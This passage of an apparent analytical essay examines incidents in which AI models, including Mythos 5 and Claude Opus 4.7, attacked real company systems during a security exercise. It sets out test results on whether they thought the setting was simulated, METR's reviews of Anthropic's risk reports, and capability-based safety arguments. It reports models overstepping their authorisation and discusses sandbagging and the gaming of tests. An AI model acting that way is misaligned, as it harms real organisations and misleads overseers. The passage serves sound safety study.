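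| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped its attack in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced, or other details made to look fake | Stopped in 0% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the setting was real | Stopped in 100% |
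| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the setting was simulated | Stopped in 0% |

In the original incident, the internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped on its own after recognising a real company. It stopped in only 5.5% of the test runs, which suggests that stopping in the incident was partly luck. Each run lasted up to ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 400 actions about 90% of the time. If the same reasons kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

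Its conduct clearly depended on what it took the setting to be. The result for Mythos 5 is less straightforward. Extra signs that the setting was real, added just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had found the upload acceptable because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, raising doubts about that belief should have reduced the uploads.

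Anthropic thinks the models showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, so it sees the incidents as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

Another result fits the idea that the task itself had a strong pull. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave everything outside the exercise alone, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. This also makes the experiment with the plain statement in the table harder to interpret, because the statement may have worked either by convincing the model that the system was real or by freshly reminding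 it that such systems were off limits.

The evidence about what Mythos 5 "really" believed is weaker. When the researchers interrupted to ask whether it might be doing harm, it admitted the possibility in 27% of answers if they described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. They also used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into sentences. For 19% of the actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce unfounded output, and Anthropic treats the result only as a hint.

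Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company for a different reason. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A tester who attributed all the incidents to mistaking reality for a simulation would have missed this.

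Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic first told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

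The incidents could not have happened without the misconfiguration, since a model with no internet connection could not have reached those systems. But removing it would have changed only what the models could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

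### Low risk because of limited ability

A model with poor dispositions is not very dangerous if it cannot do much damage. This possibility is central to a disagreement about how to read Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the company's models as of July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

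In the report, Anthropic supports that rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models, what it knows about how it trained the new ones, and tests of how they behave. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt.

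Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

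The company and its reviewers agreed on the rating but disagreed about much of the argument for it. The disagreement matters little for judging whether the July models were safe enough, but it matters for the next models because greater ability affects the two reasons for low risk differently.

To simplify, suppose the risk that a model causes a catastrophe is the chance that it is disposed to cause one multiplied by the chance that it would then succeed. Suppose also that two models start with the same risk, and that their successors have the same dispositions as the originals but a 50% chance of success.

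| | Disposed to cause harm | Would succeed now | Risk now | Risk when success reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mainly because of its aims | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Safe mainly because of limited ability | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 10% |

The risk from the first model rises by a factor of 2.5 and the risk from the second by a factor of 50. No one could tell from a clean record which model they had, because neither was likely to cause a catastrophe before the increase. In the terms used for Clever Hans, the second model's safe record piggy-backs on something other than good aims, and that something is likely to disappear as developers improve the model.

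Limited ability is still a reasonable basis for confidence, and in one way a better one than good behaviour, because a model that cannot carry out an attack will fail whether or not it recognises a test. But it is hard to establish that a model lacks an ability. It may have the ability and still score low, for instance because the tester gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A model could also hold back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The argument from limited ability then depends partly on the model's dispositions, which it was supposed to make irrelevant. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger concealed abilities than the company thinks.

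METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already gave limited capabilities as one reason for agreeing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk. Newer models are much more capable, so anyone who relies on this reason has to show that it still holds for each one.

It may be getting harder to show that a model's ability is limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that models might greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blog post on the risk report adds that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.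 Saturated tests therefore can't show that a model's ability is limited.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged whether the company's argument supported its conclusion and did not retest the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

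### Checking why a model behaves safely

More realistic tests reduce the chance that a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Tests also need to include situations where the model should give up. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When researchers later told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that its apparent determination to attack came partly from having no other way to finish.

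Anthropic now runs tests based on the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models seem to have better dispositions, but they always said that their surroundings were simulated before doing anything harmful, and in these tests they were right. The 30% may therefore overstate how often they would attack a real system, or understate it if they behave more carefully when a test resembles a well-known incident.

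Records of real use avoid some of this uncertainty, since they show what a model did when the consequences were real. But they cover only situations that have already come up, and someone has to find the failures in the records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it left out some exercises that also had internet access. A second search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

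A clean record is also evidence only about how often a model fails under similar conditions. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent conversations, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations of that kind. The calculation does not cover a rare situation missing from the 3,000, or a later model with abilities this one lacked.

Internal evidence could help to distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Researchers can suppress a model's representation of being in a test and see whether it still behaves well, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If its behaviour did not change, that would be good evidence that it had not been behaving well because it recognised the test, provided that the intervention had removed the recognition and damaged nothing else. It would not show how the model would behave if it were more capable.

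All of these checks become less informative if developers train models on them. A model that has practised on a test, or on others much like it, may have learned what the test rewards without acquiring the disposition the test was meant to detect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Outsiders could judge this better if companies disclosed how closely the training resembled the tests. In CoinRun, for example, a reader who knew that the coin had always been on the right during training would have known to ask for a test with the coin somewhere else.
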